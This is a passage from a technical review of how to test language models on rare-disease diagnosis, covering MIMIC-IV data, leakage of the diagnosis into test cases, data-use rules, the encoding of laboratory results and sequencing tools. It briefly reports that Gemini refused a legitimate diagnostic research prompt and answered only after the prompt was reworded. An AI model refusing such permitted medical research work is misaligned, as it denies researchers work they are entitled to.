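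An explicit calculation needs the probability of every result under every candidate, including normal results and actual laboratory values. For thousands of rare diseases, nobody has complete tables of these probabilities, and the HPO lacks a frequency for many of the phenotypes it lists. A developer can fill the gaps with a default, as LIRICAL does, or ask a language model for the missing likelihoods. The second option brings back the estimation errors that the separate calculation was supposed to avoid, but a specialist can see and correct each number.

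## Choosing public patient data: MIMIC-IV and alternatives

Testing whether laboratory results and scans improve a list of candidate diagnoses requires data from patients with a confirmed rare disease. The data must include symptoms recorded before the diagnosis, laboratory values and scans, and the time each result became available. No public dataset offers all of this for many diseases. MIMIC-IV, which Eiz AlDin and colleagues suggested for this purpose, has real laboratory values and some real scans, but few patients with any one rare disease. Published case reports cover far more diseases, but include only the results their authors chose to report.

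### What MIMIC-IV contains

MIMIC-IV is a database of hospital records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Version 3.1 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV*, 2024) covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022. Of these, 223,452 were admitted to the hospital a total of 546,028 times, and the other 141,175 went only to the emergency department.

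MIMIC-IV stores laboratory results in a table called labevents. Each row gives the patient's ID, a code for the test, the value, its unit, the reference range and two timestamps. One is usually when staff took the sample, and the other is when the result reached the laboratory system. A fair evaluation of a diagnostic model has to use the later timestamp, because a slow test from the first day may have come back long after the doctors made their decision.

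Johnson and colleagues deliberately left the data uncleaned, so impossible values and other recording errors remain. Version 3.0 accidentally changed the codes of some laboratory tests, so a program written for version 2.2 could select the wrong test without warning. Version 3.1 restored the old codes, which makes it a safer choice than 3.0.

Several other datasets cover the same patients. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains the discharge summaries and radiology reports, and *MIMIC-CXR Database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024) contains the chest X-rays. The patient count for the X-rays comes from the official MIMIC website, and the figures for electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) come from ECGBench's *MIMIC-IV-ECG*.

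| Dataset | Contents | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV 3.1 | Laboratory values, prescriptions, billing codes, intensive care measurements | 364,627 |
| MIMIC-IV-Note 2.2 | 331,794 discharge summaries | 145,915 |
| MIMIC-IV-Note 2.2 | 2,321,355 radiology reports | 237,427 |
| MIMIC-CXR 2.1.0 | 377,110 chest X-ray images from 227,835 examinations, with reports | 64,588 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | 800,035 ten-second electrocardiograms | 161,352 |

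Another linked dataset contains echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart. For CT, MRI and other ultrasound scans, these datasets have the radiologist's report but not the images. A model that reads images could therefore look at a patient's chest X-ray but not a brain MRI like the one that changed the diagnosis of the boy with darkening skin.

The datasets also cover different years. The X-rays date from 2011 to 2016. The notes were released in January 2023, before Johnson and colleagues added the 2020–2022 admissions, so those admissions probably have no notes.

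### Joining one patient's records

Every dataset uses the same patient number, called subject_id. To protect privacy, Johnson and colleagues moved each patient's dates to a random point between 2100 and 2200, but used the same shift for all of that patient's records. Two blood tests taken four hours apart are still four hours apart. The procedure for one patient is:

1. Choose an admission from the admissions table and note its subject_id, its admission number (hadm_id) and its start and end times.
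2. Use both numbers to find the discharge summary and the radiology reports.
3. Take the patient's rows from labevents that fall within the chosen period, and look up each test code in a second table, d_labitems, to get the test's name. The period should start before admission, because labevents includes some results from the emergency department and outpatient clinics, and a search by admission number alone could miss them.
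4. Find the patient's chest X-rays by subject_id and keep those with a date inside the period. If the patient entered the hospital on 1 January 2105 and left on 3 January, an X-ray dated 2 January belongs to that stay.
5. Choose a cut-off time and delete every result that arrived after it.

The fourth step needs the dates because the X-ray examination numbers are random. Patient 10000032, the example in the X-ray documentation, has four examinations, and their order can't be determined from their numbers. The last step requires judgment because MIMIC-IV doesn't record when the doctors reached the diagnosis. A developer might use data from the first 24 hours of the stay, or everything up to the confirmatory test.

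Dates in MIMIC-IV cannot be compared between patients. Two people admitted in "2130" may have come to the hospital ten years apart, and the database places each patient only within a three-year band, such as 2014 to 2016. Developers who want to train on patients from earlier years and test on patients from later years have to split the data by these bands.

In MIMIC-IV, 64,588 patients have a chest X-ray, so at most that many can also have laboratory values and a discharge summary. The true number is lower because some of them were never admitted to the hospital and have no discharge summary. It is lower still if the X-ray must come from the same admission. In *MIMIC-RD*, 14.5% of sampled patients had a confirmed rare disease. If that share applied here, at most about 9,400 patients would have a rare disease and all three kinds of data. The patients with X-rays are also not a random sample.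 They all had a chest X-ray in the emergency department, so they are more likely than others to have had heart or lung problems.

### Who is missing

MIMIC-IV is a poor match for the patients who most need help with a rare diagnosis. Its patients are all adults, but many rare diseases begin in childhood, so the boy with darkening skin would not be in it. They also came to the hospital with an urgent problem, whereas people who spend years without a diagnosis mostly see doctors in clinics. The data come from one American hospital, which has its own laboratory methods and test-ordering practices.

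Each disease also has very few patients. The 145 patients in *MIMIC-RD* had 120 rare diseases, so accuracy for any single disease would usually depend on one or two people. A larger sample would help with the more common rare diseases, but most of the thousands of diseases on Orphanet's list would still have no patients or almost none.

Many of the patients with a rare disease probably knew about it before they arrived at the hospital. The medical students reviewing the *MIMIC-RD* cases judged whether the patient had the disease, not whether doctors had discovered it during that stay. A patient already diagnosed with Marfan syndrome who comes in with pneumonia would count as having a rare disease, even though the hospital didn't need to diagnose it. A useful test set would keep only patients whose notes show that the diagnosis was new, so it would be much smaller.

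### Why billing codes miss rare diseases

The quickest way to find patients with a disease is to search the hospital's billing codes, which follow the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). But according to Eiz AlDin and colleagues, over half of Orphanet's codes have no direct equivalent in the ICD. Hospitals have to bill these diseases under broader codes, so a search cannot separate them from other diseases with the same code.

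*RareAgents* (2024) still used billing codes to build a dataset for testing drug recommendations. It matched the codes in MIMIC-IV to Orphanet and to OMIM, a catalogue of genetic diseases, and ended up with 4,760 patients and 18,522 admissions. Those patients are about 2% of all patients admitted to the hospital, far below the 14.5% that Eiz AlDin and colleagues found by searching the notes. Missing codes can explain only part of the gap, since *RareAgents* also dropped patients with a single admission or incomplete records.

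Searching the notes finds more patients but takes more work. It also depends on the disease's name still being in the notes, and de-identification may have removed it.

### Tests that a doctor chose to order

MIMIC-IV contains a laboratory result only if someone ordered the test. An order for a specialised test shows what the doctor suspected, while an order for a routine blood count reveals little. For example, few doctors measure very long chain fatty acids unless they are considering adrenoleukodystrophy or a related disease. If that test appears in the input, a model can include adrenoleukodystrophy in its differential diagnosis without using the test's value.

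If doctors ordered a test because they already suspected the disease, its presence in the record leaks their suspicion to the model. This would make added results look more useful than they are, since the test would not have been in the record before anyone had thought of the disease. One check is to give the model the test names without the values. If accuracy rises almost as much as it does with the values, the model is mostly relying on the doctors' suspicions.

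Selective testing also distorts the sensitivity and specificity used to calculate a likelihood ratio. Doctors already suspected the disease in patients who had a specialised test, so abnormal results are more common among them than among other patients. People who have the disease but never had the test may be in the database as healthy controls. Estimates made directly from MIMIC-IV would therefore apply to patients whom doctors already suspected, and could be badly wrong for everyone else.

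### What a discharge summary gives away

Most researchers who use MIMIC notes start from the discharge summary because it describes the whole stay in one document. Deleting the "Discharge Diagnosis" line doesn't hide the diagnosis, because a clinician who knows it usually writes the rest of the summary with it in mind.

A developer should remove the account of the hospital stay, the discharge medicines and the instructions to the patient, because they often name the disease or its treatment. The past medical history can name a disease that the patient has had for years. The list of medicines taken before admission can be nearly as revealing, since hydrocortisone tablets suggest failing adrenal glands. The "Pertinent Results" section is a less obvious problem, because it contains the results that the summary's writer thought worth keeping after the stay. The full set in labevents also includes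 the normal and irrelevant results that a doctor would have had to read through at the time.

The history of the present illness is the safest section because it covers events before admission, but an author who knows the diagnosis may still give more space to the symptoms that fit it. The emergency department records in MIMIC-IV-ED, another linked dataset, are probably a better guide to what doctors knew at the start, though they are much shorter.

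The notes also have gaps, because Johnson and colleagues used software to find names, dates and other personal details and replaced each with three underscores. In earlier work, the method caught 99.9% of such details in radiology reports. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also removed harmless words, including clinical terms and parts of section headings, so that "Discharge ___" could introduce either the patient's condition or their destination.

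This may affect rare diseases more than common ones. Many are named after people, such as Addison's disease, Marfan syndrome and Loeys-Dietz syndrome, and software that looks for names could easily delete them. A search of the notes for the disease would then miss the patient. The name will remain in other notes, so a model could get much more help from one patient's notes than from those of another patient with the same disease.

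### Datasets built from MIMIC-IV

Preparing cases from raw MIMIC records takes months, and several teams have published prepared cases for others to use. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIMIC-CDM, a dataset of 2,400 patients who came to the emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflammation of pouches in the bowel wall). The dataset separates each case into history, physical examination, laboratory results and imaging reports, so a model can receive them one at a time or all at once.

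None of the four conditions is rare, and standard tests separate them well, so MIMIC-CDM is more useful as a template than as a test for rare diseases. Its radiology reports can also reveal the diagnosis without naming it. Of the 957 patients with appendicitis, 791 had a report that directly described the appendix as dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid, so removing the word "appendicitis" from these reports would hide very little.

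MIMIC-Note-Extract is much larger. Schwethelm and colleagues converted 300,720 discharge summaries into tables, using fixed rules for simple sections and Google's Gemini models for complicated ones. They kept 16 sections, three of them as the original text. The conversion cost about €1,900, less than one cent per admission, so a hospital could afford to do the same with its own notes.

Three doctors compared samples of the extracted items with the original text. Accuracy ranged from 99.8% for allergies to 92.2% for pertinent results, the section that matters most for diagnosis. That section was also empty for about a fifth of admissions. At 92.2% accuracy per item, about four in five patients with 20 extracted results would have at least one wrong if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in the messiest notes, so the share would be lower.

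Developers should therefore take laboratory values from labevents and use MIMIC-Note-Extract for information that is in no other MIMIC-IV table, such as physical examination findings. The same team used MIMIC-Note-Extract's tables to assemble 10,000 test cases covering 19 conditions, which suggests that a set of rare disease cases could now be built. Someone would still have to find the patients and check that each diagnosis was new.

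### RarelensBench and the origin of its cases

RarelensBench, the dataset behind *RareLens*, contains 42,836 cases of rare diseases and 114,689 cases of common ones. Chen and colleagues report that the rare disease cases cover more than 7,000 conditions. This count must include subtypes or groups, because Orphanet lists only 6,527 diseases.

The team searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for case reports on every disease in Orphanet and kept up to 100 reports for each, which produced 267,369 cases. It then added 159,334 cases from a set of MIMIC discharge summaries and the 2,400 from MIMIC-CDM. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, removed cases with too little detail and divided the rest into stages of care. Other models used the final diagnosis to label each case as rare or not. In a sample of 1,000 cases, these labels matched those of human reviewers 99.2% of the time, so they are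 probably good.

A bigger concern is that a model could separate rare from common diseases by recognising the source of each case, without any medical reasoning. Most of the rare cases are probably published reports, because the PubMed search used the names of rare diseases, and most of the common ones probably come from MIMIC, whose records cover ordinary hospital patients. MIMIC-IV has no children, so a child's case must come from a published report. Case reports also describe striking findings in polished prose, while hospital notes are full of abbreviations and underscores. Rewriting every case in the same format would hide some of these differences, but not the patient's age or the kind of detail recorded.

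GPT-5, which had no training on RarelensBench, separated rare from common cases almost as well as the trained model did, scoring 0.905 against 0.917 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Learning to recognize a case's source during training therefore cannot explain most of the performance, although GPT-5 could still have benefited from the more striking descriptions in published reports.

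Chen and colleagues also tested their system on 371 rare and 916 common cases from outside the dataset, with less reassuring results. It caught 78.4% of the rare cases, about the same as before, but its overall accuracy was no higher than 82.9%. Its specificity must therefore have been at most about 85%, compared with 93.5% on RarelensBench, so its false-alarm rate at least doubled. This drop could mean that the model had learned to recognise MIMIC patients as common cases, or that the common cases in the outside group were harder. Reporting accuracy separately for each source would help to distinguish these explanations.

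*RareAlert* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same team, describes a version with 158,666 cases, 38,737 of them rare, and a much smaller trained model. Yet the two papers report identical sensitivity, specificity and share of alarms that were correct. That share, 81.8%, fits the later dataset. The earlier dataset has a smaller proportion of rare cases, so the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 79%. The earlier paper's description of its data therefore probably doesn't match the experiment it reports.

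*RareLens* showed that diagnostic accuracy rose with follow-up results, and the source problem doesn't affect this finding because the test used only rare cases. But RarelensBench can't be used to test whether laboratory results help separate rare diseases from common ones, because its common cases have no results from after the first visit. The first-visit information also comes from documents written by people who already knew the diagnosis.

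### Alternatives to MIMIC

Case reports are the only public source that covers most rare diseases, and they often include laboratory values and pictures of scans. However, doctors tend to publish unusual cases, and they select the results that support the diagnosis. Many of these reports are also in language models' training data. A developer can reduce this overlap by using only reports published after the model's training data ends.

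A phenopacket is a standard file that lists one patient's findings as HPO terms. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, used 5,213 phenopackets that specialists had prepared from 726 publications on 378 genetic diseases. The files record the findings doctors observed and those they looked for but did not find. But laboratory results appear only as terms, without the values.

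The original case reports were public, yet the best language model in that study, o1-preview from 2024, ranked the correct disease first in only 23.6% of cases. Evidently, a model that could have been trained on a report won't necessarily recognise the patient from a list of terms, although newer models may have memorised more of the reports.

*RareAgents* also used the public part of RareBench, which has 1,197 cases from Europe, China and Canada. Each case has at least three coded symptoms and a diagnosis. *RareAlert* uses a different dataset that is also called RareBench.

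The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, the American programme whose patients Shyr and colleagues studied, has the most suitable patients, because other doctors had already failed to diagnose them. But there are few of them, and researchers have to apply for the records. Two other American collections could help check results from MIMIC-IV. The eICU database has laboratory values from intensive care patients at many hospitals but no scans. Stanford's INSPECT has hospital records and CT images from patients whose doctors were looking for blood clots in the lungs. Neither team chose its patients for rare diseases.

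The last column of the table is a judgment based on how openly each source is available.

| Source | Kinds of data | Rare disease coverage | Access | Chance that models trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV and linked sets | Laboratory values, notes, scan reports, chest X-rays, electrocardiograms | Many diseases, very few patients each | Training course and signed agreement | Fairly low |
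| MIMIC-CDM | History, examination, laboratory values, scan reports | None | Same as MIMIC-IV | Fairly low |
| Published case reports | Text, selected results, some pictures | Most known diseases | Mostly open | Very high |
| Phenopackets | HPO terms, present and absent | 378 genetic diseases in the 2026 study | Open | High |
| RareBench, public part | Coded symptoms | 1,197 cases | Open | High |
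| Undiagnosed Diseases Network | Clinical summaries, test results, genetic data | Very hard cases, small numbers | By application | Low |
| eICU | Laboratory values, no scans | Not selected for rare disease | Same as MIMIC-IV | Fairly low |
| INSPECT | Hospital records, chest CT scans | Not selected for rare disease | Signed agreement | Fairly low |

The risk that a model was trained on MIMIC-IV data is fairly low but not zero, because researchers sometimes publish data derived from it. Eiz AlDin and colleagues, for example, link to their benchmark file on GitHub, a public code-sharing website where companies that collect training text could find it. In 2022 the MIMIC team removed 15,748 patients from the public release to keep as a test set. A hidden set like this is the surest protection against testing a model that was trained on the answers.

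For now, it is probably best to use MIMIC-IV to test whether a model can handle real laboratory tables, including normal results, odd units and errors, and recent case reports to test whether it can recognize the diseases. A gain that appears only in the case reports may come from how their authors chose which results to report.

### Access and privacy rules

PhysioNet, the research data website that distributes MIMIC-IV, doesn't charge for access, but applicants must take a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement. The agreement forbids trying to identify patients or sharing the data with anyone else, and it limits use of the data to scientific research. Researchers who publish results openly must also release their code.

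The guidelines on the MIMIC-IV page go further. Under them, researchers should treat any dataset or model derived from the data as sensitive and share it only through PhysioNet, under the same agreement. A company that trains a model on MIMIC-IV therefore needs legal advice before installing it in hospitals. Using the data only to test a model raises fewer difficulties.

The rule on outside language models has caused confusion. Hager and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers could not use MIMIC data with services such as OpenAI's or Google's, and tested only models they could run themselves. In 2026, Schwethelm and colleagues sent discharge summaries to Gemini through Google's cloud, using a setting that prevents Google from keeping the data.

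The 2024 statement was stricter than PhysioNet's own advice. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) banned sending the data to OpenAI directly but suggested Microsoft's Azure version of the same models if the researcher opted out of human review. The current rule is PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), dated 24 September. It repeats that the agreement prohibits sending data to third parties through an API, and sets conditions for researchers who use cloud services anyway. The service must not store the data, train on it or let staff read it. The researcher must verify this and must not use the service if its practices are unclear. PhysioNet strongly recommends running models locally and endorses no provider.

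The notice is awkwardly worded, but it is best read as permitting an outside service only when all three conditions hold. The approach Schwethelm and colleagues took can meet these conditions, unlike an ordinary chatbot account. PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026), which runs to November, announces no later change. Anyone repeating the *RareLens* pipeline would have to check each service separately, because the pipeline sent its cases to several companies' models.

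Some researchers cannot get the data at all. PhysioNet's *2025 News* (2025) reports that a US Justice Department rule led the site to block certain datasets for users in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba, North Korea and Venezuela, and for people elsewhere with specified ties to those countries. For everyone else, the main obstacle is the wait for approval. In June 2026 PhysioNet warned of significant delays in approving new users because of staffing changes, so a team that plans to use MIMIC-IV should apply well before it needs the data.

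## Giving laboratory and genetic results to the model

A language model receives laboratory results as text, so a developer must decide which results to include, how to write each value and what order to put them in. Presentation can change the model's answer even when the data stay the same. When Hager and colleagues rearranged the examination, laboratory and imaging sections of their abdominal pain cases, the accuracy of Llama 2 Chat, a 2023 model, on pancreatitis varied by up to 18 percentage points.

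### All results or only the abnormal ones

MIMIC-CDM has about 58 laboratory results per patient. Hager and colleagues shortened the prompt by leaving out the normal ones, and accuracy generally rose. But their models could take in only 4,096 tokens, about 2,400 words, while the longest case ran to 15,023. Extra information could also lower accuracy. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis was 21.6 points higher with the history and laboratory results alone than with the examination and scan reports as well. Current models accept far longer inputs, so the study is weak evidence for leaving out normal results today.

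Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, tested DXplain, an expert system that Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s. It compares a patient's findings with more than 2,680 stored disease profiles and ranks the diseases that explain those findings. DXplain listed the correct disease slightly more often when the team entered every finding, including laboratory results (26 of 36 cases), than when they entered only the findings that doctors had picked out as relevant (23 cases).

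Three cases are weak evidence, but the study also shows that doctors are inconsistent in choosing which findings matter. Three doctors reviewed each case without knowing the diagnosis. In a sample of the cases, all three agreed on only about a fifth of the findings that at least one considered relevant. A developer who asks doctors to choose the important results will get a different prompt from each doctor.

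Normal results can also rule diseases out, and a model can't use them if the software has removed them. The safer default is to include every result available at the chosen cut-off time, mark the abnormal ones, and run an abnormal-only version as a comparison.

### One blood panel in two encodings

The table shows five tests for the boy with darkening skin. The ACTH and cortisol values are his, but the sodium and potassium values are invented. Low sodium and high potassium are typical of failing adrenal glands. The last two columns show what a model would receive if the software passed on only the number or only a label.

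| Test | Full result and reference range | Number only | Label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTH | above 1,250 pg/ml (7.2–63.4) | 1250 | high |
| Cortisol | 238.5 nmol/L (198.7–797.5) | 238.5 | normal |
| Sodium | 130 mmol/L (135–145) | 130 | normal |
| Potassium | 5.3 mmol/L (3.5–5.1) | 5.3 | normal |
| Very long chain fatty acids | not done | blank | blank |

The labels follow the rule that Feldman and colleagues used for DXplain, which stores laboratory results only in relative terms such as "high" or "normal". To keep trivial abnormalities from skewing the list, they counted any value within 5% of a reference limit as normal. For sodium, 5% of the lower limit is nearly 7 mmol/L, so a value of 130 becomes "normal", although most doctors would want to explain it. The potassium result also becomes "normal". A fixed percentage doesn't work for every test, because sodium normally stays within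 a narrow range while ACTH varies widely.

Like HPO terms, labels don't show how abnormal a result is. The boy's cortisol is labelled "normal", but his ACTH is about twenty times the upper limit, and healthy adrenal glands would respond to that by making far more cortisol. If the software then dropped the normal results, the model would receive only "ACTH high", which fits both adrenal failure and a pituitary tumour that makes too much ACTH. The missing cortisol result would help distinguish them, because cortisol is usually high with such a tumour.

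Numbers alone preserve the size of each abnormality but omit information needed to interpret it. If a model took 238.5 to be in μg/dl, the boy's cortisol would appear to be about eight times the upper limit, which suggests the opposite of adrenal failure. The bare ACTH value also omits the word "above", so the model would treat a lower bound as an exact measurement.

Giving the number and the label together avoids most of these problems. A line in the prompt might read "Cortisol, blood, 8 am, before treatment: 238.5 nmol/L, reference range 198.7–797.5, within range, near the lower limit". Ordinary software should work out the label, because it can easily compare a number with two limits, which language models have not always done reliably. Hager and colleagues gave three versions of Llama 2 laboratory results with their reference ranges and asked whether each value was below, within or above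 its range. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Low results | High results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 26.5% | 50.1% |
| OASST | 70.2% | 77.2% |
| WizardLM | 45.8% | 24.1% |

Llama 2 Chat scored below the 33% expected from random guessing on low results, as did WizardLM on high ones. These models are long out of date, and a current model would probably do well on the task. But calculating the label in advance takes almost no effort and removes one possible source of error.

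If a record lacks reference ranges, software can look up standard ones. *Towards Evaluating the Diagnostic Ability of LLMs* (2025) tested models on real hospital patients and found that the best ones missed 0.5% of the conditions that were clearly inferable from the data. Adding a lookup step reduced this to 0.2%. The models already missed few conditions without it, and a standard range is a poorer guide than the range from the patient's own laboratory.

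### Repeated tests and tests nobody did

Hospital patients often have the same test many times. Hager and colleagues kept only the first value of each test, to show the patient's condition before treatment. This would have worked for the boy, whose ACTH became normal with treatment. It would work less well for a patient with kidney disease. A creatinine level that has been high for years suggests different causes from one that has doubled in two days, and the first value alone can't distinguish them.

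A reasonable compromise is to give the earliest, most abnormal and latest values, each with its date, and the start date of any treatment that affects the test. Nobody appears to have compared this format with a full table of results in rare disease cases, so a developer would have to test both.

A missing result is harder to represent. A blank can mean that nobody ordered the test, the result is pending, the laboratory rejected the sample or the software failed to find the value. In Hager and colleagues' system, a model that requested a test received "NA" if the software couldn't match the test's name. In the boy's panel, the blank is the most useful row because it shows that a blood test that could still reveal adrenoleukodystrophy has not been done. A model that treated the blank as "normal" would wrongly rank the correct disease lower.

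Phenopackets already distinguish observed phenotypes from excluded ones, and Reese and colleagues wrote software that puts the two into a prompt as separate lists. A version for laboratory results would need a third list for tests that are pending or not done.

That third list can reveal the diagnosis, just as the names of ordered tests can, so the developer should use the same fixed list of tests for every patient in an evaluation.

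It is also uncertain how best to write the normal results. In Heston and Hwang's test, Claude Opus 4.8 did better when one sentence covered all the absent findings. The equivalent for a blood panel would be "all other results in this panel were within range". This is shorter than listing each result, but it would leave out that the boy's cortisol was low-normal, and it is true only if the laboratory ran the whole panel.

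### What happened when researchers added laboratory results

The 36 cases that Feldman and colleagues used are unusually good for testing whether laboratory results help. They describe real, difficult patients from three academic medical centres, and the team found no sign that anyone had published them, so the models probably hadn't seen them in training. The doctors who wrote the cases removed any result that made the diagnosis obvious. The team asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 for at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood, first without the laboratory results and then with them. The table gives the number of cases in which the correct disease appeared.

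| System | In the top 25, without results | In the top 25, with results | In the top 5, without results | In the top 5, with results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DXplain, all findings | 20 (56%) | 26 (72%) | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 15 (42%) | 23 (64%) | 7 | 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 14 (39%) | 21 (58%) | 10 | 8 |

All three systems found more of the correct diseases when given laboratory results. But Gemini placed the correct disease in its top five in two fewer cases. That drop could easily be chance, especially since these models can give different lists on repeated runs. The team also had to reword Gemini's prompt halfway through, after Gemini refused to answer.

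The correct disease was on the list more often when the systems had laboratory results, but the study can't show whether those results shorten the list, because every list had 25 places. The differences between the systems were not statistically significant, and the team did not report a significance test for the effect of the laboratory results. The researchers work at the hospital that makes DXplain, and the first two authors entered the findings themselves, though without knowing the diagnoses.

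Some of DXplain's failures would affect any system that relies on stored disease profiles. In one case the key result was an abnormal antibody in the blood, but the profile for the correct disease, cryoglobulinaemia, didn't include it. In several others, common findings such as fever and anaemia fitted many diseases equally well, and DXplain ranked the common diseases above the rare one. The language models listed the correct disease in six of the nine cases that DXplain missed in every version. Combining the systems would therefore have covered 33 of the 36 cases, but the doctor would have had to read a much longer list.

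Bhasuran, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary analysis of the impact of lab results on large language model*, made a similar comparison with 50 published case reports and five models, including GPT-4. Accuracy rose by up to 30% with laboratory results. The scoring gave half credit for a close but inexact diagnosis, so changing five of the 50 answers from wrong to close would raise the score by five percentage points without adding any correct diagnoses. Half credit is also hard to interpret for rare diseases. For example, "Addison's disease" was a close answer for the boy, but it left him without the right diagnosis for three years.

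Because the case reports were public, some may have been in the models' training data. In a Florida State University news item (FSU, 2025), one of the researchers calls the lists "very comprehensive in covering all possible diagnoses". Such lists may reassure a doctor worried about missing something, but if they include every possible diagnosis, they don't narrow the choice.

Laboratory results can't add much when the cases are easy. In *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, two versions of Claude 3.7 diagnosed 98.3% of common cases from the history and examination alone. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that most models in a 2026 Mass General Brigham study became more accurate when given laboratory results and imaging. Since the models received both, the laboratory results alone may not explain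 the gain. The researchers switched off web search and extended reasoning, which probably made the models weaker than the ones doctors use.

### How recent models handle laboratory cases

Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, tested three much newer models on 100 cases from a textbook of laboratory medicine and pathology. Two specialists scored the answers without knowing which model had written them. They also flagged any answer that gave clearly unsafe advice or clearly contradicted medical guidelines.

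| Model | Fully correct main diagnosis | Clearly unsafe advice (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 88% | 2% (0.2–7.0%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84% | 4% (1.1–9.9%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 5% (1.6–11.3%) |

The intervals overlap too much to show which model is safest. The study probably also underestimates how often the models would give unsafe advice in a hospital. The specialists flagged only obvious dangers, so an answer that ordered too many tests or delayed urgent care could go unflagged. The cases came from a textbook, which gives a tidy selection of relevant results and may have been in the models' training data. Each model answered each case only once, so the study can't show how often a safe answer would become unsafe on a repeated run.

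Even so, the results suggest that reading a clean laboratory value is no longer the main difficulty. Ulutaş and Pekmezci did not test repeated measurements, missing or contradictory results, or problems with the sample, all of which are common in hospital records.

### Errors that begin before the model

A laboratory result can be wrong before any software handles it. If red blood cells break open during or after sampling (haemolysis), they release potassium and some enzymes into the sample. The laboratory then accurately measures a potassium level that is higher than the patient's. A model could take this as evidence of kidney disease or adrenal failure. Errors can also hide a disease. ACTH breaks down quickly in a warm tube, so a slow trip to the laboratory could have made the boy's ACTH level look less abnormal than it was.

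Errors like these limit how strongly any single result can support a diagnosis. If 1% of samples give a falsely high potassium, at least about 1% of people without the disease will have a high result. The likelihood ratio for a high result then can't be much above 100, however rare a truly high potassium is in healthy people. A system that estimated the ratio from carefully collected research samples would give a high result too much weight on an ordinary ward.

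Laboratories often detect haemolysis and add a comment. In MIMIC-IV, the labevents table has a column for comments and a specimen number that links all the results from one sample. A developer should give the model the comment with every result from that sample that haemolysis could affect. Many programs omit the warning because they keep only the value and unit.

Two laboratories can also get different numbers from the same blood because they use different methods, or assays. Many hormone assays use antibodies, and some antibodies also bind to similar molecules. Prednisolone, a common steroid medicine, can register as cortisol in some assays and make failing adrenal glands look healthy. Each value given to the model should therefore come with the reference range of the laboratory that measured it. If a series of results mixes two assays, it may appear to show a change when the patient's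 level has stayed the same.

Wrong units can cause much larger errors. For cortisol, 1 μg/dL equals about 27.6 nmol/L, but the conversion factor differs by substance, so a program needs a table of factors for each test. The program should keep the original value beside the converted one and flag impossible results instead of silently correcting them.

Dividing each value by the upper limit of its reference range helps guard against mislabelled units. The boy's ACTH is at least 19.7 times the upper limit, even if the value and the range carry the same wrong unit. The ratio should be given alongside the value, because some abnormal results look harmless as ratios. A sodium of 130, for example, is 0.96 times its lower limit.

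Developers can measure how much such errors matter by deliberately adding them to test cases. For example, they could raise the potassium value in a set of cases and add a haemolysis comment to half of them. If the candidate lists change equally in both halves, the model is not using the comment.

### Genetic sequencing as a laboratory result

Most rare diseases are genetic, and sequencing often settles the diagnosis. An exome test reads the parts of a patient's DNA that code for proteins and lists the variants, or places where they differ from a reference sequence. According to *Integration of Machine Learning-Based Pathogenicity Prediction and Phenotype Matching Improves Variant Prioritization*, each exome or whole-genome test returns thousands of variants for a specialist to review. Nearly all of them are harmless. The raw file doesn't show which ones matter, so other software usually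 shortens the list before the language model receives it.

Exomiser, which many diagnostic laboratories use, scores each variant on how likely it is to damage a gene and on how well the diseases linked to that gene match the patient's phenotypes. It can also rank diseases from phenotypes alone. Reese and colleagues tested it this way on 5,213 cases, and it ranked the correct disease first in 35.5% and in the top ten in 58.5%. The corresponding figures for o1-preview, the best language model, were 23.6% and 36.8%.

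This comparison is good evidence about the language models of 2024 but weaker evidence about current ones. The input was also a list of HPO terms, which Exomiser was designed to use, and several of the researchers had helped develop Exomiser. Some of the published cases may have contributed to Exomiser's disease profiles. The scoring, however, was generous to the language models, because it accepted the general name of a disease when the correct answer was a specific genetic subtype.

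Sequencing data help Exomiser far more than a better phenotype list could. Reese and colleagues cite an earlier study of 4,877 patients with a genetic diagnosis, in which Exomiser ranked the correct gene first for 82.6%. This figure can't be compared directly with 35.5% because the patients were different and the target was a gene instead of a disease.

### DeepRare

*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared results with and without sequencing in the same patients. The system, DeepRare, uses a language model to coordinate more than 40 tools. It converts the patient's description to HPO terms, searches for medical articles and similar cases, and runs Exomiser on any genetic data. The language model then proposes diseases and searches for evidence for and against each one. If none holds up, the system collects more information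 and tries again.

DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 39.9% of 168 patients at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai when given phenotypes alone, and in 69.1% when also given exome data. Among 162 patients at a children's hospital in Hunan, adding exome data raised the figure from 33.3% to 63.6%. Exomiser alone reached 55.9% on the Shanghai patients, so much of the gain there probably came from sequencing and Exomiser's ranking, with the rest of DeepRare adding about 13 points.

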